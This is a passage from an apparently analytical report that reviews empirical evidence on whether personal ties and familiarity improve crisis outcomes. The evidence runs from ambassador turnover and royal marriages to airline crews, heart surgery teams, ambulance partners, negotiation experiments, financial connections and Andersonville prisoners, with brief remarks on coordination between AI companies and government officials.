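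His main outcome was the start of a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another without going to war. Disputes with the United States started in 1.9% of turnover years and 1.0% of other years. Using the instrument, he estimated that a turnover raised the chance of a dispute starting by 2.2 percentage points. He also found that American exports to the country fell by about 10%, compared with about 2% in the simple analysis.

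The calculation works like the one for royal deaths. An arrival raised the chance of a turnover three years later by about 25 percentage points and the chance of a dispute by a little over half a point. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2.2 percentage points. As a check, Malis looked at disputes and exports one year before and one year after the scheduled departure, and found no effect in either year. To produce this pattern, someone manipulating appointments would have had to foresee trouble three years ahead but not two or four.

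The dispute estimate is nevertheless imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from barely above zero to more than 4 points, and it is based on only 86 cases in which a country entered a dispute with the United States. Some of these were minor compared with war, such as the four between Canada and the United States from 1979 to 1997, which were all about fishing. The figures are also yearly, so a dispute in January counts as happening in a turnover year even if the ambassador did not leave until July.

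Malis also compared career diplomats with political appointees, who come from outside the diplomatic service. There is little reason in his estimates to think that turnover affects disputes differently in the two groups. A career ambassador's arrival had an effect of 0.7 points on disputes three years later, against 0.2 for a political appointee's, and only the first was statistically significant. He warned that presidents may send political appointees to countries where the embassy matters less. But a career ambassador's arrival also raised the chance of a turnover three years later by more, 31 points against 9, because political appointees keep to the three-year schedule less closely. Dividing the effect on disputes by the effect on turnover again gives a little over 2 points per turnover for both groups.

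### Friendship abroad or influence in Washington

When an ambassador leaves, the embassy loses the ambassador's relationships with people in the host country and influence over policy at home. Malis thinks the influence is what matters. In his account, ambassadors care more than anyone else in their government about good relations with the host country, and they use their position to protect those relations. The diplomat who fills in during a vacancy has the same legal powers but less influence in Washington, so the host government has less reason to believe that diplomat's promises.

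Some of his examples fit this well. When John Wolf became ambassador to Malaysia in 1992 and wanted to help sell American fighter planes there, he found that company heads and officials took his calls because of his title. They had not taken them when he held lower posts. In 1994, Canada was angry that American boats kept catching salmon while talks about sharing the fish were stalled. Ambassador James Blanchard persuaded the White House to limit the American catch, and the talks continued. He left in the spring of 1996, the post stayed empty into 1997, and that May Canada's coast guard began seizing American boats. Blanchard knew the Canadian fisheries minister, but Canada needed him to get a decision from Washington.

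Egypt in 1964 fits less well. Lucius Battle arrived as ambassador in late September after a vacancy of about three months. By November he was urging his superiors to renew the food aid on which Egypt depended. In December the Egyptian air force shot down an American oil company's plane, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser gave a furious speech against the United States. Battle had the rank that Malis considers important, but he and Nasser had not yet had a serious conversation, and Nasser may not have known that Battle supported renewing the aid. Over the next two years Battle got to know him and regularly explained hostile remarks from Congress before Nasser could react to them. Relations improved for a while, but Washington had also resumed the aid, so we can't credit the rapport alone.

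Malis chose these cases from the disputes behind his statistical result, so they can illustrate how a vacancy might lead to a dispute but not how often it does. The statistics can't separate the effect of relationships from that of influence, because a turnover interrupts both. Comparing diplomats who have one without the other would help. A stand-in who has spent years in the country has relationships there but little influence in Washington, while a new ambassador who has never served there has influence but no relationships. Influence probably matters more if disputes become more common mainly under experienced stand-ins, and relationships probably matter more if they do so mainly under these new ambassadors.

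*Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (Malis and Thrall 2025) uses State Department directories from 1966 to 2017 to follow individual diplomats from post to post. For each embassy, it gives the number of senior staff and the leading officers' average time in their current post, in the region and in the service. Researchers might be able to combine these figures with Malis's turnover dates to test whether a vacancy does less harm when the remaining staff know the country well.

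Malis and Thrall used the records to study how many agreements embassies reach with their host countries. They expected embassy staff to matter most when the White House was too busy to supervise them, so they looked at the months before a president's attempt at reelection. In those periods, embassies with more staff signed more agreements. A one-standard-deviation increase in staff was associated with a rise of about 18 percentage points in the rate of signing. A typical country signs 0.52 agreements in half a year. For the measures of experience, the increases were between 8 and 15 points.

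Time in post is the closest of these measures to a personal tie, but Malis and Thrall use it to capture knowledge of the country and how well the embassy's staff work as a team. The agreements are also weak evidence about crises, as many of them concern routine matters such as buying military equipment. And unlike an election campaign, a crisis draws the president's attention to the country concerned. If Malis and Thrall are right, an embassy's relationships should matter most while a disagreement is still too small for the president to notice. That would fit Malis's earlier finding, which was about whether disputes start, not how they end.

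### Summits, visits and similar leaders

Presidents and prime ministers form ties mostly by meeting, and their meetings are easy to count. In *Summit Meetings*, Druckman and Wallensteen listed all 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014 and compared the number in each year with the armed conflicts either country was fighting. They concluded that conflicts led to meetings but that the meetings did not help manage the conflicts.

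This is weaker evidence against personal ties than it sounds. Leaders often meet when things are going badly, and Druckman and Wallensteen had nothing like a royal death or a rotation schedule to separate the effect of a meeting from the reason for holding it. They also studied only one pair of countries over 72 years, which leaves few observations.

Druckman and Wallensteen's count of meetings is also a poor measure of ties. It treats the three-day conference in Tehran in 1943 the same as a conversation of about ten minutes between Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin in 2014. They say they left trust out because it is hard to measure from records of events. Meetings can even make a relationship worse. At Camp David in 1978, Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt came to dislike each other more, and President Jimmy Carter had to deal with them separately, though they still reached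 an agreement.

Earlier research on official visits has similar limits. According to Druckman and Wallensteen, William Thompson and George Modelski studied 124 summits between 1948 and 1971 and concluded that the meetings at least partly reflected strains among the great powers. Agnes Simon studied more than 2,000 meetings attended by American presidents since the Second World War and found generally positive effects, especially on economic relations. But most such meetings are between friendly governments, and a president may visit a country because trade with it is already growing.

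Malis and Thrall show that presidents travel abroad least in the six months before they seek reelection, and no foreign government chooses those dates. But embassies are also supervised less during the campaign, so a researcher who used the election calendar as an instrument for visits would mix the effect of fewer visits with the effect of less supervision.

COLT, a dataset of leaders' foreign travel released in 2025, makes some better comparisons possible. Researchers can use travel records to check which leaders had met before a dispute began, instead of relying on the leaders' later recollections. They could also separate ties from formal channels by looking at what happens when one of two leaders who have met several times loses office. Deaths in office and term limits would be more useful for this than election defeats, because voters may remove a leader for mishandling the relationship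 being studied. Travel records will still omit telephone calls and can't show whether two leaders who met eight times trusted each other.

Some researchers ask instead whether similar leaders, such as two former soldiers, are less likely to fight each other. Similarity is easy to measure because leaders' biographies are public, but it is not a personal tie, since two generals can have identical careers without ever meeting. If similar leaders do fight less, the reason might be that they understand each other, or that countries with similar politics choose similar leaders and have less to fight about. Introducing two leaders would not make them more alike, so neither explanation would show that personal ties prevent wars.

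Researchers have also worked from lists of crises. The International Crisis Behavior project catalogues international crises from 1918 onward, and researchers have used its American cases to code how presidents made their decisions. This coding captures leaders' deliberations better than any count of meetings. But a list of crises leaves out disputes that officials settled early, and coders who know how each crisis ended may judge the decisions by their outcomes.

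### From kings and ambassadors to other people

These studies give little support to the first of the four claims set out at the start, that crises end well more often when the people in charge have ties. Closely related monarchs did not clearly fight less, and American and Russian leaders met more when there was more conflict. But because people form ties where they expect trouble, these findings are weak evidence about the second claim, that ties improve outcomes on average.

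Benzell and Cooke's results from royal deaths are the best evidence for the second claim, if "ties" includes family connections between rulers who may never have met. Malis's results support a narrower statement, that keeping an established ambassador in place makes disputes less likely, and personal ties may be part of the reason. Both studies estimate only average effects, so neither can show that a tie decided a particular crisis, which is the third claim.

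The fourth claim, that deliberately building ties will help in a later crisis, gets more support from the royal study than one might expect, because families arranged these marriages on purpose, often to keep the peace. But Benzell and Cooke measured what happened when a connection broke, and they point out that creating one might not have an equal and opposite effect. They tried to test this using the sexes of rulers' firstborn children, since a prince and a princess could marry and two princes could not. The results pointed the same way, but there were too few such marriages to be sure. Malis also studied departures, and his findings are a better argument for filling posts quickly than for introducing strangers to each other.

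A royal marriage was also a much bigger commitment than an introduction at a conference. Dowries could cost as much as keeping an army for a year, and each family entrusted a child to the other. Kings usually ruled for life and had a large say in whether to go to war. The estimated effect of their family connections was smaller after 1800, when constitutions increasingly limited royal power, although the difference could be due to chance. Most officials today have less power than those kings and leave their posts much sooner.

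The head of an AI company may be more like a king in this respect than a safety researcher at the company is. Two researchers at rival companies might trust each other completely, but if neither can get a training run stopped, they are in the position of the diplomat who fills in between ambassadors. If Malis is right about why turnovers matter, their friendship will help mainly when at least one of them can persuade the people who decide.

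Kings and ambassadors were trying to prevent a fight between two sides that wanted different things, and hostages and credible promises help with that. Emergency managers at FEMA and in Texas, however, all wanted to rescue people from the flood. Knowing each other could still have saved them time, but evidence about whether it does has to come from people who were already on the same side.

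## What crews, doctors and negotiators show about familiarity

Airline pilots, heart doctors and ambulance crews deal with emergencies often enough for researchers to compare colleagues who know each other with colleagues who don't. Like Richardson and Kidd, these colleagues are on the same side. Their employers keep schedules and billing records of who worked with whom, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember about each other. Negotiators want different things, but researchers can randomly choose which of them get acquainted first.

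### Pilots on their first day together

The National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. In 15 of them, the files showed whether the captain and first officer had flown together before that day, and 11 of those accidents happened on their first day together. In 16, the files showed whether they had flown together before that flight, and 7 of those happened on their first flight together.

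Interpreting these figures requires a base rate, so the Board asked four airlines how long, on average, the same two pilots stayed together during one month in 1993. If an average pairing lasts *n* flights, about 1/*n* of all flights are a crew's first. With an average of ten flights, for example, about one flight in ten has a new crew.

| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
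| Accident crews | 7 of 16 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | not available |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | not available |

The small passenger airline changed its crews most often. Even if every airline had changed crews that often, and familiarity made no difference to safety, the chance that 11 or more of 15 accidents happened on a crew's first day together would be less than 1 in 1,000. So would the chance that 7 or more of 16 happened on a crew's first flight together.

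At the small airline's rate, first flights made up 10.5% of flights but 44% of accidents, or about 4.2 times their share of flights. Later flights made up 89.5% of flights and 56% of accidents, or about 0.63 times their share. A first flight was therefore roughly between six and seven times as likely as a later one to end in this kind of accident. Accident files alone could not show this because they leave out the flights that landed safely, a case of selection on the outcome. The airlines' schedules supplied those flights.

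The estimate could still be badly wrong. The files had no information about earlier days for 22 of the 37 crews, and investigators may have been more likely to record that two pilots were strangers than that they knew each other. In the worst case, none of the crews with missing data was new, and the shares fall to 11 of 37 (30%) for first days and 7 of 37 (19%) for first flights. The first share is no higher than the small airline's ordinary rate for first days, and the second is a little under twice its ordinary rate for first flights. The true shares are probably somewhere between these and the original estimates. The comparison also uses schedules from only four airlines, all from after the accidents. If the airlines that had accidents changed their crews more often than those four, new crews would be overrepresented for that reason alone.

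Other factors could explain both the new pairings and the accidents. More than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in that job. Airlines may move junior pilots around more, so inexperience could account for both the new pairing and the mistake. Of the 31 flights with information about delays, 17 were running late, and a disrupted schedule can both rush a crew and require a last-minute substitute. The Board checked one such possibility, that captains prefer to fly the plane themselves on a first flight with a new first officer. Captains were flying in most of the accidents, but they were not especially likely to be flying when the crew was new.

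In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member failed to notice or question a colleague's mistake. The NTSB explained in *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, that a first officer may hesitate to question a captain's decision for fear of seeming to challenge his authority. Questioning a captain is probably harder for a first officer who met him an hour ago. But one who has flown with the same captain for months may stop checking his work.

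### Tired crews and permanent crews

Flight simulators avoid some of these problems because every crew can face the same emergency. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (1986), Foushee, Lauber and colleagues at NASA used a simulator to study fatigue, not familiarity. They put 20 volunteer airline crews through a realistic flight with an unexpected mechanical fault. Half the crews flew it two or three hours after finishing three busy days of short flights, and the other half after at least three days off. The crews who had just come off duty were more tired, as expected, but they talked to each other more and an expert observer rated their flying as better.

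In an explanation quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers say that most of the tired crews had just flown together for three days, while the rested pilots usually had not flown together recently. When they compared crews that had recently flown together with crews that had not, they found that familiarity mattered far more than fatigue. The familiar crews made fewer serious errors, according to the NTSB review.

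This is better evidence than the accident files in one respect, since the familiar crews did not get an easier flight. But the researchers had not set out to vary familiarity, and they found the explanation after seeing the result. They wrote that "in hindsight, the finding shouldn't have been a surprise at all", as Fischhoff's experiments would lead us to expect from anyone who has just been surprised. The tired pilots had also flown within the past few hours, while the rested ones had not flown for days, so some of the difference may have come from recent practice, which a pilot can get with any partner. With only 20 crews, and most of the familiar ones in the tired group, the effects of familiarity and practice are hard to separate.

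A second simulator study had the opposite result. *Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) compared nine permanent US Air Force tanker crews with eight crews who had been together only a short time. Both groups flew the same mission, including an emergency. The permanent crews made 4.4 minor errors per mission and the new crews 2.6, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations (p = 0.036). The two groups did not differ in major errors or in how well they worked as a team.

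Finding no difference in major errors is weak evidence, because a comparison of nine crews with eight would miss even a true difference of one standard deviation about half the time. The difference in minor errors is also uncertain, because it was one of several outcomes and would not have been significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the permanent crews' errors may also have been harmless. Two people who have flown together for years may leave out a callout because each knows what the other is about to do, and an observer with a checklist would count that as a mistake.

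Both studies could be right, because they compared different amounts of familiarity. NASA's crews had been together for days, while the Air Force kept its permanent crews together indefinitely. Two pilots might learn each other's habits in the first few days and, as Barker and colleagues suggested, become careless much later. Most officials whom AI strategists want to introduce to each other would be at the early end of this range, where the evidence that familiarity helps is better.

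### Doctors who had shared patients before

The largest study of familiarity, Chen's *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (2021), examined whether heart patients survived treatment. Its data came from 2008 to 2016 records for a random fifth of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The patients it studied had blocked heart arteries, and either a doctor widened the artery with a balloon and a small tube called a stent, or a surgeon built a bypass around the blockage. One doctor performs the procedure, and other doctors look after the patient on the ward before and afterwards, about three on average for a stent and six for a bypass.

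Chen measured how much the operating doctor and the ward doctors had worked together in the previous two years:

shared work = Σ (share of this patient's ward visits made by doctor *j*) × (doctor *j*'s past visits to the operating doctor's patients).

Suppose one ward doctor has made 20 such visits and provides three quarters of this patient's care, while another has made 4 and provides the rest. The patient's score is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16.

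The study comes close to a natural experiment because many of these patients arrive through the emergency department. Hospitals set the ward doctors' schedules weeks ahead, and someone having a heart attack can't wait for a preferred doctor to come back on duty. Chen compared patients of the same operating doctor, so differences in surgical skill can't explain the results. Patients with familiar and unfamiliar teams also looked equally ill on arrival. Chen used their age and medical history to predict death rates, which came to about 5.9% for both groups of stent patients and about 9.1% for both groups of bypass patients.

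| Emergency patients | Stent | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 75,931 | 14,122 |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 5.95% | 9.06% |
| Reduction for one standard deviation more shared work (percentage points) | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 2.4 |
| Reduction as a share of all deaths | 10% | 14% |

The schedule determined which doctors a patient got, but ward doctors who had often worked with a particular surgeon may have been better doctors anyway. When Chen adjusted for the ward doctors' specialty, age, medical school and other characteristics, the estimate for stents fell from 0.85 points to 0.59. Unrecorded differences between the doctors could explain some of the remaining 0.59 points, although Chen's tests suggest that they would have to be unusually large to explain all of it.

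Another possibility is that doctors who get on well arrange to work together, and would have done well from their first case. To test this, Chen followed the same pairs of doctors over time, using both emergency and planned patients. Pairs' results improved by 0.99 points for stents and 1.31 for bypasses for each standard deviation of shared work, which would not happen if good chemistry were the whole explanation. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth claim at the start of this report, that people can build a useful tie, as long as building it means treating patients together.

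Familiar teams saved lives even though their surviving stent patients spent about 6% less time in hospital and had about 4% fewer tests, with similar reductions for bypass patients. It seems more likely that the doctors had learned how to work together than that they had simply tried harder for each other, which we would expect to lead to more tests and longer stays. In Chen's interviews with nine doctors, ward doctors said they knew which drugs and stents a familiar colleague would want. Operating doctors said that ward doctors who knew them told them about complications sooner, when there was still time to operate again. Both groups also mentioned trust.

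Learning should matter most when there are few rules to follow, and some of Chen's other results fit this. Among stent patients, shared work reduced deaths by 0.87 points in the oldest quarter and 0.41 points in the rest. It reduced deaths by 1.04 points when the doctors belonged to different medical practices, but made no detectable difference when they belonged to the same one. The pattern for bypasses was similar but could be due to chance. If the stent pattern holds for emergency managers, knowing someone in another agency should help them more than knowing someone in their own.

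There are two possible explanations for that difference. Doctors in the same practice may share rules for handling patients, which would mean that a formal arrangement can substitute for a personal tie. Or they may already know each other from chatting in the corridor or at lunch. In that case, casual contact can replace shared work, and organising dinners could help too. Chen mentions both explanations but can't tell from the data which is right.

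One standard deviation of shared work is about five ward visits for stents in Chen's data, but the data cover only a fifth of patients, and Chen's simulations put the real figure at about 41. For bypasses it is about 96. Chen also calculated that if hospitals halved the number of ward doctors each operating doctor worked with, from about 150 to 75 over two years, the death rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, or 4%. That is a large gain for a change that needs no new drug or machine, but few officials could work through dozens of real crises with the same counterpart.

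Familiarity also helped experienced doctors less, though among doctors performing stent procedures, the benefit would disappear only for one about four standard deviations more experienced than average. An official facing a new kind of crisis has little relevant experience, so a familiar colleague might help her more, but they will also have had little chance to practise for it.

### Ambulance partners

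In London, a scheduling rule comes close to assigning ambulance partners at random. Experienced paramedics usually have a steady partner, but new recruits spend their first two years filling in for people on leave and taking unpopular shifts. Schedulers place them based on rest periods, notice and distance from home, not on who works well together. *Learning from Many* (Akşin, Deo and colleagues, 2020) covers 5,773 ambulance journeys by 81 of these recruits in 2011. Some worked mostly with one partner, in one case for 76% of journeys, while another recruit had 34 partners that year and spent no more than 20% of journeys with any of them.

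Akşin and colleagues asked whether it was better to know one partner well or to have worked with many. They measured how concentrated a recruit's experience was by squaring the share of past journeys with each partner and adding the squares. The score is 1 for a recruit who has had only one partner and 0.1 for one who has split her journeys equally among ten. They then looked at how long crews took to pick up a patient (30 minutes on average) and to hand the patient over at the hospital (16 minutes on average).

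Recruits who had worked with a wider range of people were quicker at the scene, where there are few fixed procedures and a newcomer can learn from watching how different colleagues cope. At the hospital, where staff follow standard forms, variety helped only once a recruit had enough experience. Akşin and colleagues think both familiarity and variety are useful, since familiar partners coordinate better and varied partners teach each other more. But they estimated that a schedule designed for variety would outperform one designed for familiarity by about 9.2%.

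The benefit of working with many partners is different from the benefit of knowing one of them well. A recruit who has learned a better way to get a patient down a staircase can use it with a partner he has never met. If something similar is true of officials, someone who has worked with 20 counterparts may handle a crisis better even when dealing with a new one. Evidence that well-connected officials do well would then make any particular relationship look more valuable than it is.

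The London result may not apply widely. Recruits have more to learn than senior staff, and a faster pick-up is not necessarily better for the patient. Akşin and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' study of a hospital emergency department, which found only limited benefits from having had many partners. They suggest that the results differ because Kim and colleagues counted partners instead of measuring how evenly people had divided their time among them.

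American ambulance records seem to support familiarity much more strongly. *Teammate familiarity and risk of injury in emergency medical services* (Patterson, Weaver and colleagues, 2015) combined shift and injury records from 14 ambulance organisations, covering 60,701 pairs of colleagues. Pairs who worked a single shift together had 33.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers, and pairs who worked ten or more had 0.3. After adjustment for the organisation, the injury rate among the most familiar pairs was 97% lower.

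An effect that large is suspicious, and the way Patterson and colleagues counted shifts may have inflated it. They included all the shifts a pair worked together during the study, even those after an injury. If a paramedic hurts her back on her first shift with a new partner and stays home for months, the pair may never work together again. The records will then show an injury in a pair with only one shift together, as if unfamiliarity had caused it. About a sixth of the injuries led to time off work and more than a quarter to restricted duties, so this could have happened often. Counting only the shifts before each injury would avoid the problem.

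The rates are also hard to reconcile. Pairs with ten or more shifts must account for at least 60% of all shifts, and they had so few injuries that the average across all pairs could be at most about 6.5 per 100. Yet the study's overall rate was 17.5. Perhaps the researchers could not match many of the injuries to a particular pair. The London study is a better guide to cause and effect, even though it measured minutes instead of injuries.

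### A phone call before the negotiation

All the people in these studies did the same job together. Negotiation researchers have tested something much closer to an introduction. Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues (1999), in *Long and Short Routes to Success in Electronically Mediated Negotiations*, had business students from two universities negotiate in pairs by email. They varied whether the two students came from the same university and whether they first exchanged photographs and some personal information. Pairs with neither a shared university nor this exchange were more likely to deadlock.

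In *Schmooze or Lose* (2002), Morris, Nadler and colleagues tested the effect of a short phone call before a negotiation by email. Pairs who first chatted about themselves got on better and reached better outcomes than pairs who went straight to email. Janice Nadler made the same case to lawyers in *Rapport in Legal Negotiation* (2004). Law students who had made small talk by phone were more likely to reach a deal.

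The researchers decided who got the introduction, so sociable people or natural allies can't explain these results, as they could in most studies of real diplomats. The experiments also show that a few minutes of contact can be enough to have an effect. But they should not count as three independent findings, because Morris was an author of the 1999 and 2002 papers and Nadler of the 2002 and 2004 ones. Another team would have to repeat the experiments before we could be confident about the size of the effect.

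The experiments also made it easy for rapport to help. Email removes tone of voice and facial expression, so a friendly call may make up for a problem that two officials talking by phone wouldn't have. Exercises like these usually allow a deal that both sides would prefer to no deal, so negotiators who deadlock have mostly just failed to find it. In some crises no such deal exists, and small talk can't create one. The students also negotiated soon after chatting, while officials who meet at a conference may not need each other for three years. The experiments don't show how much goodwill would be left by then.

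### What a dinner builds

Familiarity can mean at least three things. *Shared practice* is knowing how someone does a job because you have done it with her. *Liking* is enjoying her company. *Trust* is expecting her to tell the truth or to do her work well, and you can trust someone's honesty without knowing anything about her skill. Old colleagues often have all three, so they are easy to confuse under the word "relationship". Two pilots who have come to dislike each other after three days in the same cockpit still know how the other flies, while ministers who have been friends since university may never have made a decision together.

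The evidence on crews and doctors is mostly about shared practice. None of the researchers measured whether the pilots or doctors liked each other. The doctors mentioned trust to Chen, but they may have earned it by treating patients together. The gains were also largest where there was most to learn. The negotiation experiments are mostly about liking and a little trust, because a chat about hobbies doesn't show how someone behaves in an emergency.

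People who work together also learn who knows what. Researchers writing for EMS1, a news site for ambulance workers, report that hospital trauma teams with more shared experience asked fewer questions and hesitated less because they knew whose skills to rely on. People can learn some of this outside an emergency. After a few meetings, a government official may know which engineer at an AI company understands its security and which one only speaks well about it.

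A dinner can build liking and perhaps some trust in the other person's honesty. Judging by the negotiation experiments, that may be enough to keep an email exchange from breaking down. A dialogue, a series of meetings between the same people, gives them time to learn who knows what, how the other side uses certain words, and whether its members keep their promises. Neither gives people much practice at deciding together under pressure, which Chen's doctors and NASA's tired crews had.

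A joint exercise would come closer, and organisers could choose participants at random. A safety researcher and a government official could spend a day working through a simulated theft of an AI model. The researcher might discover that when the official says "we're looking into it", nobody has started, and that the official answers text messages but not email. They could learn this without becoming friends. However, simulated emergencies may teach less than real ones, and one day is far less than the shared work behind Chen's results.

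## When a tie helps its holder but not necessarily everyone else

In Chen's study of heart treatment, the doctors' ties benefited patients. Research on financial crises more often measures what the holder of a tie gained, such as a higher share price, a cheaper loan or a bailout. Such a gain may have come at other people's expense, so it is not in itself evidence that anybody handled the crisis better.

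Suppose two counties flood on the same night and a state dispatcher has ten rescue helicopters. He would normally send five to each county, but he knows one of the sheriffs and sends her seven. The death tolls below are invented.

| | Deaths in the connected county | Deaths in the other county | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad floods, five helicopters each | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Equally bad floods, seven and three | 7 | 15 | 22 |
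| Worse flood in the connected county, five each | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Worse flood in the connected county, seven and three | 12 | 15 | 27 |

If the floods are equally bad, the dispatcher's favour to the sheriff leads to two more deaths overall. If the sheriff's flood is worse and the dispatcher believes her when she says so, three fewer people die overall. A researcher who only compared the two counties would find fewer deaths in the connected county in both cases, and the gap would be larger in the case where the tie did harm.

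### Share prices and the new Treasury Secretary

In 2008 Timothy Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Benjamin Strong had in the 1920s. On the afternoon of 21 November, at the height of the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate him as Treasury Secretary. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) asked whether financial firms became more valuable if their executives knew him. They counted each firm's meetings with Geithner in his published schedule for 2007 and 2008. They also counted each firm's links to him through shared board memberships, for example at charities and business groups.

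Bank shares were moving sharply for many reasons that week, so the researchers had to estimate what each connected firm's shares would have done without the news. For each one, they blended the returns of unconnected firms whose shares had moved most like its own over 250 earlier trading days. The firm's *abnormal return* is its actual return minus the blend's return. The government also rescued Citigroup that weekend, so the researchers left out the firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's, including the largest banks.

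That left only 12 firms that had met Geithner. Their abnormal return was about 6% by the end of the first full trading day and about 12% after ten trading days. Of 5,000 random groups of unconnected firms, 97.5% had a first-day abnormal return below 3.6%. Firms with ties to Geithner had not gained unusually from earlier good news for banks, such as the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008. Firms with links to the other leading candidates did not gain significantly from his nomination.

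In January 2009 a Senate committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes, which put his confirmation in doubt. If investors valued the connection, the same firms' shares should have fallen. Over the next four trading days, shares of firms that had met him did 7.9 percentage points worse than the others, then recovered some ground once his confirmation looked safe. This result is less precise than the first, and many estimates that adjusted for firms' size and finances were not significant.

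Acemoglu and colleagues think investors expected Geithner to have unusual freedom to act and little time, and to turn to people he knew for advice and staff. Nearly all his senior advisers at the Treasury were indeed people he already knew, many of them from Wall Street. The researchers found no sign of corruption.

This evidence avoids hindsight, the main problem with memoirs, because investors traded before they knew how the crisis would end. It also partly separates the effect of personal ties from that of formal channels. Meeting bankers was part of Geithner's job in New York, but when he moved to the Treasury he kept his acquaintances without the New York office's formal channels.

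Share prices show what investors expected the firms' owners to gain. They don't show whether Geithner's acquaintances helped him make better decisions for the country, or whether the expected gain would come from taxpayers or competitors. The owners may not have received that gain, since connected firms were no more profitable than others in 2009 and 2010. The researchers suggest the connection worked like insurance against a worse collapse that didn't happen.

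### When an executive changes jobs

A company may get a cheap loan because it has used the same bank for years, or because its finance director knows the banker. Karolyi (2018), in *Personal Lending Relationships*, separated these explanations by looking at companies that changed executives. The company's history with its banks stays the same, but the new executive knows different people.

Companies often replace executives because of trouble that also affects their loans. Karolyi therefore used deaths and retirements at other companies. When an executive dies or retires, the company may hire a replacement from a nearby firm or one in the same industry, leaving that firm with a vacancy that its own finances did not cause.

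After such changes, companies borrowed 4.1 times as often from lenders their new executive knew. Loans from those lenders were 12.5% larger and had interest rates about 0.2 percentage points lower, which saves $1 million a year on a loan of $500 million. The advantage did not exist before the executive arrived, so the executive probably brought it. It was larger in recessions. During the 2008–2009 crisis, companies with strong personal ties to lenders cut investment less and were less likely to lay people off. Karolyi estimates that they would have invested $30.8 billion less if their ties had been weak.

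Employees who kept their jobs benefited, but total investment rose by the full $30.8 billion only if no other company lost credit as a result. Banks were short of money in 2008, so a larger loan to a friend's company may have meant a smaller loan to a stranger's company. If a banker gave a friend a lower interest rate than the risk justified, the bank's shareholders may also have lost money.

There is a good case that lenders gain too. *Friends with Money*, a study of about 20,000 commercial loans between 2000 and 2007, tested whether such ties harm a bank's shareholders or help it choose borrowers. The magazine strategy+business reports that companies with a school or work connection to the lender got cheaper and larger loans, and that their credit ratings then improved compared with those of other borrowers. This suggests the bankers knew something good about these companies that strangers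 had missed. Most of these loans were made before the crisis, though, and bankers may judge a friend less well when the friend is desperate.

*Do Relationships Matter?* examined what happened when loan officers went on leave. Their borrowers were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to miss payments or default, so the interruption hurt both the borrowers and the bank. The harm was smaller when the bank expected the absence, as with maternity leave, probably because the officer had time to brief a colleague. Some of a tie's benefits can therefore pass to a successor.

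The strongest evidence that both sides can gain comes from a randomised experiment with small businesses at India's largest commercial bank. *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India* reports that borrowers repaid much better when a manager called them regularly, whether the same manager always called or the bank picked one at random from a small team. Regular contact may therefore matter more than attachment to one person.

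### Which banks got bailout money

In October 2008 the Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Capital Purchase Program, the largest part of the bailout. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) tested whether political connections affected which banks got the money. Connections could work through favours, leading the government to back weaker banks and earn less on them. They could also give officials better information, in which case connected banks should be better investments. Both explanations predict that connected banks get more money, so only the banks' later performance can distinguish them.

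The study covers 529 eligible public banks and leaves out eight of the largest recipients, which might have received money regardless of their connections. Of the 529, 424 applied and the government approved 337. After adjustment for size and financial condition, a bank was 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval if it had a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator, and 6.3 points more likely if its representative in Congress sat on a key finance subcommittee. Banks that had lost such a connection shortly before the programme had no detectable advantage, which makes it less likely that connected banks were just better applicants.

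Most of these connections are not personal ties. A bank can be headquartered in a congressman's district without anyone at the bank knowing him, and even a former regulator on its board may never have met the official who read its application.

Before the bailout, connected and unconnected recipients performed about equally well. Afterwards, the most connected 25% saw their return on assets fall by 0.2 percentage points a quarter relative to the least connected 25%, and their share returns by 1.4 points. Duchin and Sosyura conclude that the pattern fits favours rather than better information. Taxpayers bore part of the cost, because all the banks paid the same dividend and the government's extra profit depended on their share prices.

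The evidence from share prices is weaker than it looks. If connections insure banks against a collapse, as the Geithner study suggests, they lose value when the danger passes, so connected banks' shares will lag even if the government chose well. But this would not explain why these banks also earned less on their assets.

A bank can also be a poor investment and still help the economy. The bailout was meant to steady the financial system, and Duchin and Sosyura accept that returns leave out benefits such as jobs and financial stability. Li (2013) also found that politics influenced who got the money, but that the money still increased bank lending significantly. Li used banks' connections as an instrument, as Benzell and Cooke used royal deaths, so the estimate mainly reflects banks that received money because of their connections. It doesn't show whether other banks would have lent even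 more with the same money.

It is also unclear whether funding connected banks left less money for others. The Treasury could spend up to $250 billion on the programme but invested about $205 billion, so it could approve one bank without refusing another.

### Friends at Andersonville

Prisoners of war have to survive on a fixed supply of food that they share. About 40% of the Union soldiers held at Andersonville, a Confederate prison camp in Georgia during the American Civil War, died there. In *Surviving Andersonville*, Costa and Kahn (2005) used a database of 35,323 of the roughly 45,000 men who passed through the camp. Survivors often credited friends in their diaries, but a database that includes the dead can show whether the men who died had friends too.

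Nobody recorded who was friends with whom, so Costa and Kahn counted the men in the camp whom each prisoner probably knew already. Each additional man from a prisoner's own company, a unit of about 100 soldiers, lowered his risk of death by 0.3 percentage points. Each additional man from his regiment who shared his surname, and was probably a relative, lowered it by 3.4 points.

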